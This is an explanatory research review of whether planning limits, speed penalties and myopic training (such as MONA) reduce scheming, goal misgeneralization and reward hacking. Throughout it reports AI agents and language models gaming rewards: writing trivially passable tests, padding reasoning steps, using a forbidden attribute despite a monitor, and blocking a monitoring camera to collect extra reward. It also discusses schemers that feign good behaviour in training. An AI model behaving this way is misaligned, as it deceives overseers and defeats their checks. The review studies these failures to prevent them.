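A time penalty might have a safety benefit that Hubinger and colleagues' argument about proxies leaves out. Safety researchers hope that a preference in training for programs that run fast would work against scheming, in which a system behaves well during training as a means to some other goal. They call any such preference a speed prior, using the term more loosely than Schmidhuber, who proposed the speed prior in 2002. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* describes his version as a probability distribution that gives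 low probability to strings that no program can compute efficiently.

Paul Christiano set out the intuition in *Open question* (2018), which asks about the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem. If a circuit contains a schemer that reasons about whether to make good predictions and concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just make good predictions. Christiano did not prove that this argument always works, and thought the question had limited direct importance because realistic training also strongly favours simplicity.

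The same intuition counts against a planner that starts from the designer's objective. If the planner checks each time whether collecting coins serves that objective, and in training it always does, a smaller circuit could collect coins without the check. Removing instrumental reasoning removes the schemer's hidden goal, but it can remove a good goal in the same way.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares a schemer with a planner that directly pursues a proxy suited to the current task. The schemer may have a simpler goal, but it must repeatedly work out why it should do the task and what the task requires. The essay argues that using a stored fact usually takes less computation than deriving it again by search, because a search also has to consider wrong answers. A strong enough speed penalty therefore favours the direct planner. The essay calls this planner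 honest, but acknowledges that its proxy may still lead to the wrong behaviour in a new environment. So the penalty would guard against scheming by selecting the kind of planner identified as a risk in the pre-computation argument.

Carlsmith roughly estimates that a schemer would use at least ten steps to reason about why to do well in training, which is about 0.1% of the computation in a network that can take up to 10,000 sequential steps for each input. A schemer might have a simpler goal, but Carlsmith estimates that this would save at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith therefore thinks that the extra computation outweighs the benefit in simplicity, but warns that training may be too imprecise to respond to differences this small. The warning also applies to proxy goals. If inferring a useful subgoal from the designer's objective takes ten steps out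 of 10,000, the saving from skipping that inference may be too small to affect training.

Hubinger challenged the hope of a guarantee in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). For a sufficiently varied set of tasks, the fastest solution may be a program that itself learns a policy for each task. The penalty makes this outer program fast but doesn't require the policies it finds to be fast, and one of them might be deceptive. A commenter objected that the fastest program would already contain the right policies and wouldn't need to learn them. Hubinger replied that storing them becomes impractical when there are enough tasks. For example, it is hard to see what would beat a general search method at finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function.

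Which program is fastest can also depend on the computer that runs it. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* gives the example of a problem that takes time proportional to N log N on a simple theoretical computer with one memory tape, but time proportional to N on one with two. A penalty on computation can therefore favour different programs depending on which operations the designer counts.

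### Experiments on shorter reasoning

Language models that reason in text come closest to meeting the requirement for a price on thinking, because designers can count the tokens and already train models to use fewer of them. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three open models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems with each of three methods:

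- ThinkPrune cuts off the answer at a fixed length and rewards it only if it is correct. Thinking costs nothing below the limit.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises answers for being either longer or shorter.
- Group length penalty (GLP) compares several answers to the same problem. The shortest correct answer earns a bonus, and the longest loses the same amount.

Of these, GLP is the closest to a constant penalty per step. L1 penalises reasoning that is too short as well as too long, so it is a poor match for the penalty Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

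Lewis-Lim and colleagues then tested whether irrelevant cues changed the models' answers. In one test, the model gave advice after seeing evidence of what the user wanted to hear. Pleasing the user is a natural candidate for a proxy goal, but the training did not increase this tendency. The influence of the user's views, measured as a probability, changed by less than 0.03 in 22 of 26 comparisons and fell in the other four.

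Another test added a misleading sentence to medical questions, such as a claim that most doctors choose a particular wrong answer. These sentences had a larger effect on some models after GLP training. In Olmo3-7B, the claim about doctors raised the probability of the wrong answer by 0.25 before the training and by 0.39 after it. In Qwen3-8B, the training increased the effect by only about 0.02.

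A model that follows the majority of doctors might have acquired agreement with experts as a proxy for being right. Alternatively, it might have the same goal as before and rely on the hint because it thinks less. Results for L1 on Qwen3-4B favour the second explanation. Researchers tested one trained model with three length targets, and a claim that most colleagues preferred a wrong answer raised that answer's probability by 0.23 with a target of 3,000 tokens, 0.28 with 1,000 and 0.31 with 512. The increase for the original model was 0.21. The trained model's parameters were the same at all three targets, so a goal acquired in training can't explain the differences between them. Olmo3-7B, however, was slightly easier to sway at the highest target than at the lowest.

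The trained models also became less consistent on other tasks. The original Olmo3-7B based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on a patient's glucose level, and when asked repeatedly, it gave its most common answer 99.4% of the time. After L1 training with the middle length target, that share fell to 83.5%. This looks more like a loss of competence than a switch to a new goal, because a model that had switched goals could be as consistent as before.

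These results provide little evidence about goals either way. Training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, which offered few proxies to learn. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also compared the trained models with the originals rather than with models given the same training without pressure on length. Some of the changes may therefore come from the extra training itself.

Other experiments vary how much a trained model can reason. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models budgets of 2,480 or 16,000 reasoning tokens, and used the built-in low and high settings for three other models. All six gamed their tasks more often when allowed to reason more, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one task that it gamed less when it reasoned more. The two Claude models gamed their tasks at least as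 often with no reasoning as at any other setting.

Changing a model's reasoning budget after training doesn't change its parameters, so it can't show which goals a penalty during training would have produced. It may not even change the amount of reasoning much. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two models and found that their effort setting barely changed the length of their reasoning on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on harder tasks. The setting appeared to act mainly as an upper limit.

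None of these experiments isolates the effect of a computation penalty on a model's goals, and apparently no published experiment does. A direct test would train copies of one model with and without a penalty on reasoning, using tasks in which a proxy always agrees with the designer's objective but it takes some reasoning to see why. Researchers would then test every copy on tasks where the two goals conflict, with ample time to think. If the copies trained with the penalty still followed the proxy more often, a lack of thinking time during the test could not explain the difference.

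## What happens when a proxy goal meets a better planner or a new environment?

The bonus of 1.5 that led the depth-2 coin robot into the corridor and on to the vault can keep a robot that searches deeper from ever reaching the vault. Suppose the robot can also step back from the corridor to the door, for a reward of 0. At depths 2 and 3, the best plan it can find from the corridor is still to walk on and take the three coins, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. At depth 4, it finds a better plan, which is to step back, enter the corridor again for another 1.5, and then go to the vault. That plan is worth 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.729 × 3, or about 3.54, so the robot steps back. The same calculation leads it to step back each time it returns to the corridor, so it goes back and forth forever and never takes a coin. Its score on the designer's objective falls from 2.43 to 0.

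### A small reward for the means

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that a reward function can cause this kind of failure even if it only slightly favours the means. Their agent plans perfectly, and the fault lies entirely in the reward. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want as means to something else. Their example has three states:

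- The common state gives a reward of 0. When the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε, and otherwise it remains where it is.
- The instrumental goal gives −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- The terminal goal gives a large reward M, and the agent then always returns to the common state.

The designer wants the highest average reward per step over an endless run, so the agent should always move on. Its worst policy is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, which earns an average of −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues call such a policy severely misaligned.

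With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 out of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. It earns (−1 + 20)/17, or about 1.12, per step.

Now suppose that the designer gives the agent a proxy reward r̂ that mixes the true reward r with the value V* of each state:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

Multiplying r̂ by a positive number or adding a constant to it makes no difference. The degree of conflation is β, which is above 0 and at most 1. V* is again the value under the best policy, but here the long-run average reward is subtracted from each step's reward. In the numerical example, if we set V* to 0 in the common state, Marklund and colleagues' formulas give a V* of 16.76 at the instrumental goal and 18.88 at the terminal goal. The instrumental goal has a high value despite its reward of −1 because the reward of 20 is only one step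 away.

The agent compares the average proxy reward from always moving on with the average from staying at the instrumental goal:

| β | Proxy reward at the instrumental goal | Average if it moves on | Average if it stays | True average of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 1.26 | 1.66 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

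At a β of about 0.126, the agent switches directly from the best possible policy to the worst. At β = 0.15, the terminal goal still has a proxy reward of 19.83, about twelve times that of the instrumental goal. But the agent can collect the smaller reward at every step, whereas each visit to the terminal goal sends it back to the common state for a long wait.

The theorem is that for any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, the agent will stay at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε is small enough. But the amount of conflation needed to keep it there depends on the environment. For a minimum β of 0.01, the proof uses M above 90,000 and ε below 1/300. These values are more extreme than necessary, but with ε = 1/15, no value of M would bring the threshold for β below about 0.07.

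Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation. Some states must give high reward but be impossible to visit often. Other states must have high value and be easy to visit often, but give a reward well below average. They prove the theorem only for the three-state example, but expect the problem to be more general.

Conflation can arise when designers learn a reward function from human choices. Someone who compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour will probably prefer the one that ends closer to success, even if neither clip contains any reward. A common learning method assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, this method can learn V* as the reward (the case β = 1). With ε = 1/15, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal if M exceeds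 about 1.08.

A 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues appears to show the same pattern in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. It could collect that reward repeatedly there, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a possible remedy, which is to assume that people judge a clip of the agent's behavior by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and to learn the two separately.

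### Why an internal reward for a short-sighted agent has this flaw

Marklund and colleagues study misspecified reward functions, not limits on planning. Their result matters here because an internal reward tuned for a short-sighted agent mixes reward and value by design. It rewards means whose value the agent can't plan far enough ahead to work out.

Suppose a short-sighted planner in the same three states considers only the reward of the next state. With the designer's reward, it never leaves the common state, because moving on might bring a reward of −1, and so it earns 0. If the designer changes the internal reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to 2, the planner leaves the common state because 2 is more than 0, and then leaves the instrumental goal because 20 is more than 2. It now earns 1.12 per step by the designer's measure, which is the most any agent could earn.

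A planner that looks two steps ahead does badly with the same internal reward. At the instrumental goal, it can stay for one step and then move on, for a total of 2 + 20 = 22, or move on immediately, for 20 + 0 = 20. It therefore stays, and it makes the same choice again at the next step. An unlimited planner also stays, because 2 per step is more than the (2 + 20)/17 = 1.29 it would average by moving on. Both end up with −1 per step. The internal reward of 2 corresponds to a β of about 0.17, which is above the threshold.

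A designer who tuned the reward on the short-sighted agent would not see that the same reward could keep a better planner at the instrumental goal. The one-step planner behaves the same way for any internal reward between 0 and 20 at that goal, but an unlimited planner moves on only if the reward is below 1.25. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it gives no extra reward to an agent that stays where it is.

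### Good behaviour that depends on weak planning

A limit on planning can also hide a goal that was wrong from the start. In what Hubinger and colleagues call suboptimality alignment, a learned planner has the wrong goal but does well in training because of some defect in its planning or knowledge. Their example is a cleaning robot that wants to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well because it wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up ceases to exist. If its understanding of the world improves, it will stop cleaning.

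In a case they think is more realistic, a simple strategy for the wrong goal happens to suit the designer, but a complicated one does not. The planner behaves well until it discovers the complicated strategy. For example, suppose a coin robot wants coins regardless of who owns them, and could take ten from a neighbour's safe five steps later. Those coins are worth 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90 in its plan, against 2.43 for the three coins in the vault. At depth 3 its search doesn't reach the safe, so it goes to the vault, as the designer wants. At depth 6 it robs the neighbour. Training at depth 3 can't correct the goal, because the robot already behaves perfectly at that depth.

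An experiment by Shah and colleagues comes close to this, although the agent was limited by lack of skill rather than by a short search. The agent lived in a simulated forest with room for ten trees and earned a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped. New trees grew faster when more trees were standing. The chance of a new tree at each step was about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is to chop slowly when trees are scarce. Early in training, the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward, and nothing distinguished chopping sustainably from chopping as fast as possible. When it became skilled, it usually cleared the whole forest, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. It eventually learned to chop sustainably because it was still training and a tree occasionally grew back. In other runs, where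 an empty forest could not regrow, the agent wiped out the trees permanently.

The effect of lifting a limit therefore depends on why the agent behaved as it did:

| The agent has | Under the limit | With a deeper search |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's reward and γ, but a shallow search | It misses distant rewards | It does what the designer wants |
| The designer's reward, but a low planning discount factor | It prefers early rewards | It still prefers early rewards, until someone raises the discount factor |
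| An internal reward tuned for a shallow search | It does well | It may stay at the means |
| A wrong goal, with the harmful strategy out of reach | It does well | It carries out the harmful strategy |
| A proxy goal that matches the designer's objective in training | It does well in training | It still does well in training, but pursues the proxy more effectively elsewhere |

A shallow planner with an obvious fault may be safer to improve than a planner that already does well. More search may fix the fault, but it may also remove a planning limit that the good behaviour depends on. Such a limit can also disappear without the designer choosing to remove it, for instance if the agent collects enough data to correct its model or runs long enough to find a strategy it had missed.

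### Keys, chests and other experiments

A proxy can also fail with the same planner if, in a new environment, pursuing it no longer serves the designer's objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a robot that values the act of sweeping a dusty floor. It keeps the floor clean until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again.

The best-known experiment in which a means became an end is the keys-and-chests task of Langosco and colleagues, based on a 2019 suggestion by Matthew Barnett. The agent moves through a maze of keys and chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. It picks up any key it reaches, and reaching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

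In the test, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests. Sometimes it started trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and kept trying until the run ended. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it may have learned this goal because keys gave more frequent feedback than chests.

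A short horizon does not explain the result, because the discount factor of 0.999 gave an effective horizon of 1,000 steps. The network had no built-in planner and no memory of earlier steps, and Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate a learned planner. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can turn a means into something the agent pursues for its own sake, but it does not show that limited planning makes this more likely.

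Language models can do something similar without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had exactly two unknown values, and the model had to ask for both to work out the answer. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it often asked a needless question first, such as what 6 was.

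Different parts of one agent can learn different proxies. Langosco and colleagues' agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the value of each state and helps to train the actor. In CoinRun, the critic gave the highest values to states next to the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor seemed to be pursuing rightward movement, while the critic assigned high value to reaching the wall. If a designer added a search that used the critic to score positions, the agent might well stop at the wall, so better planning could replace one wrong goal with another.

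### Attempts at prevention

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests a way to find the situations that training neglects. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the policy's own return. An agent that pursues a proxy has high regret exactly where the proxy and the true goal conflict. The method therefore uses a program, called an adversary, to pick levels where the agent's regret is high, and trains the agent on them.

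The paper proves that a policy within some margin of the lowest achievable worst-case regret loses no more than that margin on average in any mixture of the available levels. Ordinary training has no such guarantee. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and training accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best average return, a policy that always follows the proxy can be accepted whenever the conflicting levels make up 1% of training or less. The guarantee requires a reward function that is correct in the conflicting levels, so it would not help with the kind of reward Marklund and colleagues study.

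One experiment used a new version of keys and chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the conflicting levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so the agent could open at most 3 chests in either kind of level. Ordinary training produced agents that put too much effort into keys unless at least about 10% of the levels were conflicting. In another maze, where a mouse usually found its cheese on a dish, 1% of conflicting levels was enough for the mouse to learn to seek the cheese rather than the dish.

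The most flexible adversary could edit levels as well as choose them. When it also knew the best possible return in each level, it prevented the problem in all three environments at every non-zero proportion tested, down to 0.001%. A designer rarely knows the best possible return. When the adversary had to use the best return the agent had ever achieved in that level instead, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. An agent seldom opens all the chests by luck when there are only three. If it has never done well in a level, the adversary uses a poor return as the best possible one, so the estimated regret is low.

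Another approach applies to agents that plan by proposing targets and then heading for them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that such an agent should also learn to estimate whether it can reach a target, so that it can reject those it can't. This would prevent some pursuit of wrong targets, but it would not obviously help in a maze with too many keys, because the agent can reach the keys.

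### Goals that persist after training changes

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a designer could train a weak agent with a helpful proxy and then cleanly remove the proxy once the agent is more capable. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents were then trained to reach a different object. They tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects to see which object each agent went for.

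The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents trained in two stages still valued features of the first object after the second stage, even when the second object didn't share them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

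Shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour in Brown and Young's mazes. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their own maze. When they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Guessing in advance which proxy an agent will learn is hard, but Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy, including for some kinds of training that the model was not fitted to.

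None of these experiments varied planning depth. Langosco and colleagues and the work on minimax regret varied the mixture of levels, and Brown and Young varied the order of training goals, with a fixed limit of 200 steps per run. Shah and colleagues varied the length of training episodes in their experiment with shields. These studies show what proxy goals do in new environments, but the claim that a better planner makes a proxy goal more harmful still rests on theory and worked examples.

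### Temporary goals in language models

Researchers have also tested whether language models hold on to a temporary goal after it has served its purpose. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment fund. In one version, the model's lasting goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but it first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice this and switch goals. All four models strayed further from the lasting goal when the first phase was longer.

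This resembles a means turning into an end, but the models' parameters never changed, so any new goal existed only in the text in their context. Arike and colleagues found evidence for a simpler explanation. As the record of past actions grew longer, the models became more likely to continue its pattern.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and swapped the two goals, so that cutting emissions was the temporary one. The newer models consistently recognised when the first phase was over, and most then kept close to the profit goal. In a harder version, OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini ran the 32-step first phase and the next ten steps before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned fully to the profit goal within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell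 the low-emission shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought. An agent that had adopted low emissions as its own goal would have kept buying those shares, so this looks more like a failure to undo earlier decisions than a change of goal.

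## Does a shorter horizon reduce specification gaming?

A shorter horizon can stop specification gaming, cause it or make no difference. Suppose that an agent in a racing game can drive round a small loop, which pays 1 now and another 1 every five steps for ever. It can instead finish the race, which pays 10 after ten steps and ends the run. The designer wants it to finish. With a discount factor of γ, the loop is worth 1/(1 − γ⁵) and finishing is worth 10γ¹⁰:

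| Discount factor | Value of the loop | Value of finishing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.01 | Loops |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.49 | Finishes |
| 0.99 | 20.4 | 9.0 | Loops |

The agent finishes only if γ is between about 0.84 and 0.97. Below that range, discounting shrinks the distant reward for finishing too much. Above it, the endless small rewards for looping add up to more than the 10 for finishing. A designer could stop the agent from looping at γ = 0.99 by lowering γ to 0.9, but would have to raise γ if the agent were looping at 0.5.

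With a hard cut-off, the range is narrower still. Suppose the agent gives full weight to every reward up to n steps ahead, ignores the rest and replans at each step. If n is below 10, it never counts the reward for finishing. If n is between 10 and 14, it drives to the finish. If n is 15 or more, it can plan to drive one more lap and then finish, for a total reward of 11. It drives the lap, makes the same plan again, and never finishes. The agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example put off its reward for ever in the same way.

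In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a similar, well-known case of an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a place where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

### Loops in the training of language models

Language models have learned similar loops. To give a model feedback before it reaches an answer, researchers often train a second network, called a process reward model, to score each step of the first model's reasoning. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on competition mathematics with a reward for correct answers plus the sum of these step scores. The model learned to add steps that contributed nothing. One answer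 began with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and ended with steps of a single word or an emoji. Even these scored between 0.12 and 0.20, so each one increased the total, which reached 146.42. The model became less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers.

A shorter horizon would not obviously have helped, because each needless step earned its score immediately. Gao and colleagues limited the total score instead. One of their methods reduces most step scores to zero and leaves only penalties for poor steps. The other rewards only the difference between neighbouring scores, much as potential-based shaping does. Both methods made training more stable. *SWE-MILE* (2026) applies the same idea to programming agents. An agent earns nothing for reopening a file it has already read in full, and one that breaks working code to repair it first receives a penalty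 for the break.

How training combines future rewards can matter as well as how far ahead it counts them. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a process reward model that scored general thinking higher than flawed attempts at a solution. When they valued each reasoning step by the sum of the scores still to come, the language model learned to think about problems without solving them, and training collapsed at step 25. By training step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30, compared with 39.5 before training.

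They then valued each step by the lowest score still to come, which a model cannot raise by adding steps. Training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and the average score reached 49.3. But at step 270 the model began gaming the reward again, giving empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you.", which the process reward model scored highly. Checking the final answers to about a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average score to 53.3. The number of future steps that counted was the same throughout, so these results show the effect of changing the reward, not the horizon.

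### Hacks that take several steps

In the racing game, the agent earns reward on every lap, but other hacks need preparation that brings reward only later. An agent may, for instance, weaken a test so that it can pass it later. A shorter horizon can remove the reason for such preparation.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, base a training method on this difference. They define single-step reward hacking as taking an undesired action that receives a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high return and requires at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own. They expect multi-step hacks to be harder to detect, partly because early steps can interfere with how an overseer evaluates later ones.

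MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximise the whole return. For an action aᵢ in state sᵢ, MONA keeps only the immediate reward and adds one new term:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a trained model or a hand-written rule, but must judge the action without observing its consequences. In effect, the agent has a discount factor of 0 and relies on the overseer for foresight.

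With γ = 0 and no approval, the racing agent would loop, because a lap gives an immediate reward of 1 and driving towards the finish gives no reward until the end. If the overseer gives an approval of 2 for each step towards the finish and 0 for a lap, the agent drives to the finish.

Farquhar and colleagues support the method with a theorem about incentives. They draw a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over something in the graph if it could get more reward by controlling it. According to an earlier result, the agent has this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward it is maximising.

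An action affects the current state and, through it, every later state and reward. Ordinary training counts all of these rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. With MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but nothing after them.

Even when the theorem holds, the agent still has a reason to influence the approval itself, for instance by misleading a human rater about what an action will lead to. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, so a model trained this way may still plan ahead.

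### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used language models, they gave both methods the same rewards, so only the horizon differed.

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was mainly the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed. The training set had 649 problems. Gemini already solved such problems too well for training to improve it, so the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer".

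With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which poor code could easily pass. It earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on thorough tests it had never seen. The MONA model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on those tests. These results came from ten training runs with each method.

The score for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the score for the code. Suppose simple and thorough tests both earn the full 0.1, but the model's code passes all of the simple tests and only 60% of the thorough ones. The total is then 1.1 with simple tests and 0.7 with thorough ones, so ordinary training reinforces writing simple tests. MONA trains the first step on the 0.1 alone, which is the same in both cases.

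This also means that the approval did not reward the model for writing thorough tests. The better tests under MONA may therefore come largely from the original model's habits, which training did not push it to change. Those habits also affect ordinary training. In the final experiment, both models tried the hack during training, but in early versions the original model hardly ever tried to hack, and both methods led to safe behaviour.

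In the second experiment, the model handled simulated loan applications in two steps. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that using a forbidden attribute of the applicant would improve the score. The attribute affected the model's decisions after ordinary training, despite a monitor, but not after training with MONA. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using the attribute, and the ordinary model scored higher.

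The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, directly tested different horizons. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in, so the agent should earn the reward only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, which takes a few more steps but doubles its reward.

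Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's optimisation horizon from 1 step to 50, the full length of a run. With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon did what the designer wanted, and agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. With random errors in the approval, an agent with a very short horizon more often failed to push any box into the hole. Even with large errors, though, the agent performed well without hacking at an intermediate horizon, as in the racing game.

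The safe range also depended on how many steps the hack took. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, and the more it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it started hacking. A designer will not usually know how many steps a hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious estimate.

Of three neural networks given ordinary training on this task, two learned to hack and the third did not. In another test, the starting network always hacked, and MONA trained it to push in a single box. MONA therefore doesn't work only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

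### A slightly longer horizon can be worse

Farquhar and colleagues point out that a longer horizon does not always increase an agent's return. In their counterexample, an agent that optimises over one step gets a total reward of 91, and one that optimises over two steps gets −91. These totals can arise if one path gives successive rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the first path. The two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the second. An agent that optimised over all three steps would take the first path.

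A short-sighted agent may also begin a long hack by accident if the preparation happens to earn an immediate reward. It then needs only enough foresight to carry out the rest. For example, if blocking the camera earned a small reward of its own, a one-step agent might block it without considering the second box. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, because they think an agent would rarely stumble on a long hack that also looks good to its overseer.

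A designer can also choose a horizon between the two extremes. The agent then optimises the sum of its rewards over M steps and the overseer's approval at the end, as in leaf evaluation. This lets the agent itself plan further ahead, but it also allows hacks that fit within M steps.

### The approval becomes the objective

A MONA agent maximises its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, so only the approval can make it act for the sake of the future. Like the reward, the overseer's judgement may be a flawed proxy for what the designer wants, and later rewards do not correct its errors. Suppose the overseer in the racing game mistakes a lap for progress and gives it an approval of 2, the same as a step towards the finish. A lap is then worth 3 and a step towards the finish is worth 2, so the agent loops for ever. An ordinary agent with γ = 0.9 and no approval would have finished the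 race.

Approval can teach an agent to hack even when the overseer forecasts the stated reward accurately. As with shaping, if approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, a one-step agent will follow that policy. But the policy is best according to the stated reward, so it may be a hack if that reward has a loophole.

The Camera Dropbox experiment avoided this by calculating the approval from a different reward, which subtracts 1 for a second box. A designer who could write such a reward could train the agent on it directly. MONA would be more useful where an overseer can recognise a sensible step but cannot specify a correct reward or detect every hack.

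Approval also loses its benefit if it depends on actual outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed model completed each application after the agent's first step, and the resulting score served as the approval. The forbidden attribute then affected decisions again. The agent no longer had any reason to prepare a hack for its later self, but it could earn approval by preparing one for the fixed model.

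Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after the agent's action.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward.
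5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer judges the consequences.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the approval includes all the reward it collects.

The last method is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. The main experiments used the second method. Even the third can go wrong, because traders in a prediction market might correctly forecast that a hack will earn a high reward without mentioning that it is a hack. The overseer would then approve the action for a reason they did not understand.

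In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested approval that comes from a trained model. Heath first confirmed the original contrast in the data released by Farquhar and colleagues. Ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time and to the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA and accurate approval, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. These numbers come from the original runs, so they are not an independent replication.

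Heath then trained one classifier to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent trained with this approval never hacked, but it did what the designer wanted only 11.9% of the time. Heath had trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and did only one training run for most settings. An agent that can barely push a box into the hole has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the approval was safe. With more training, the agent might learn the task or learn to exploit errors in the classifiers. Heath notes that learned approval brings back the original difficulty, because the classifiers are also proxies.

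A language model acting as overseer has similar weaknesses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained on another model's judgements can learn to exploit the judging model's blind spots and biases. The designer no longer has to collect human ratings, but the reward still differs from what the designer wants.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in a video-editing agent. The agent received one reward for the outcome and another from a judge that scored each step. After update 30 of training, the judge's scores kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent continued to call tools to gather evidence but often stopped before producing a final result.

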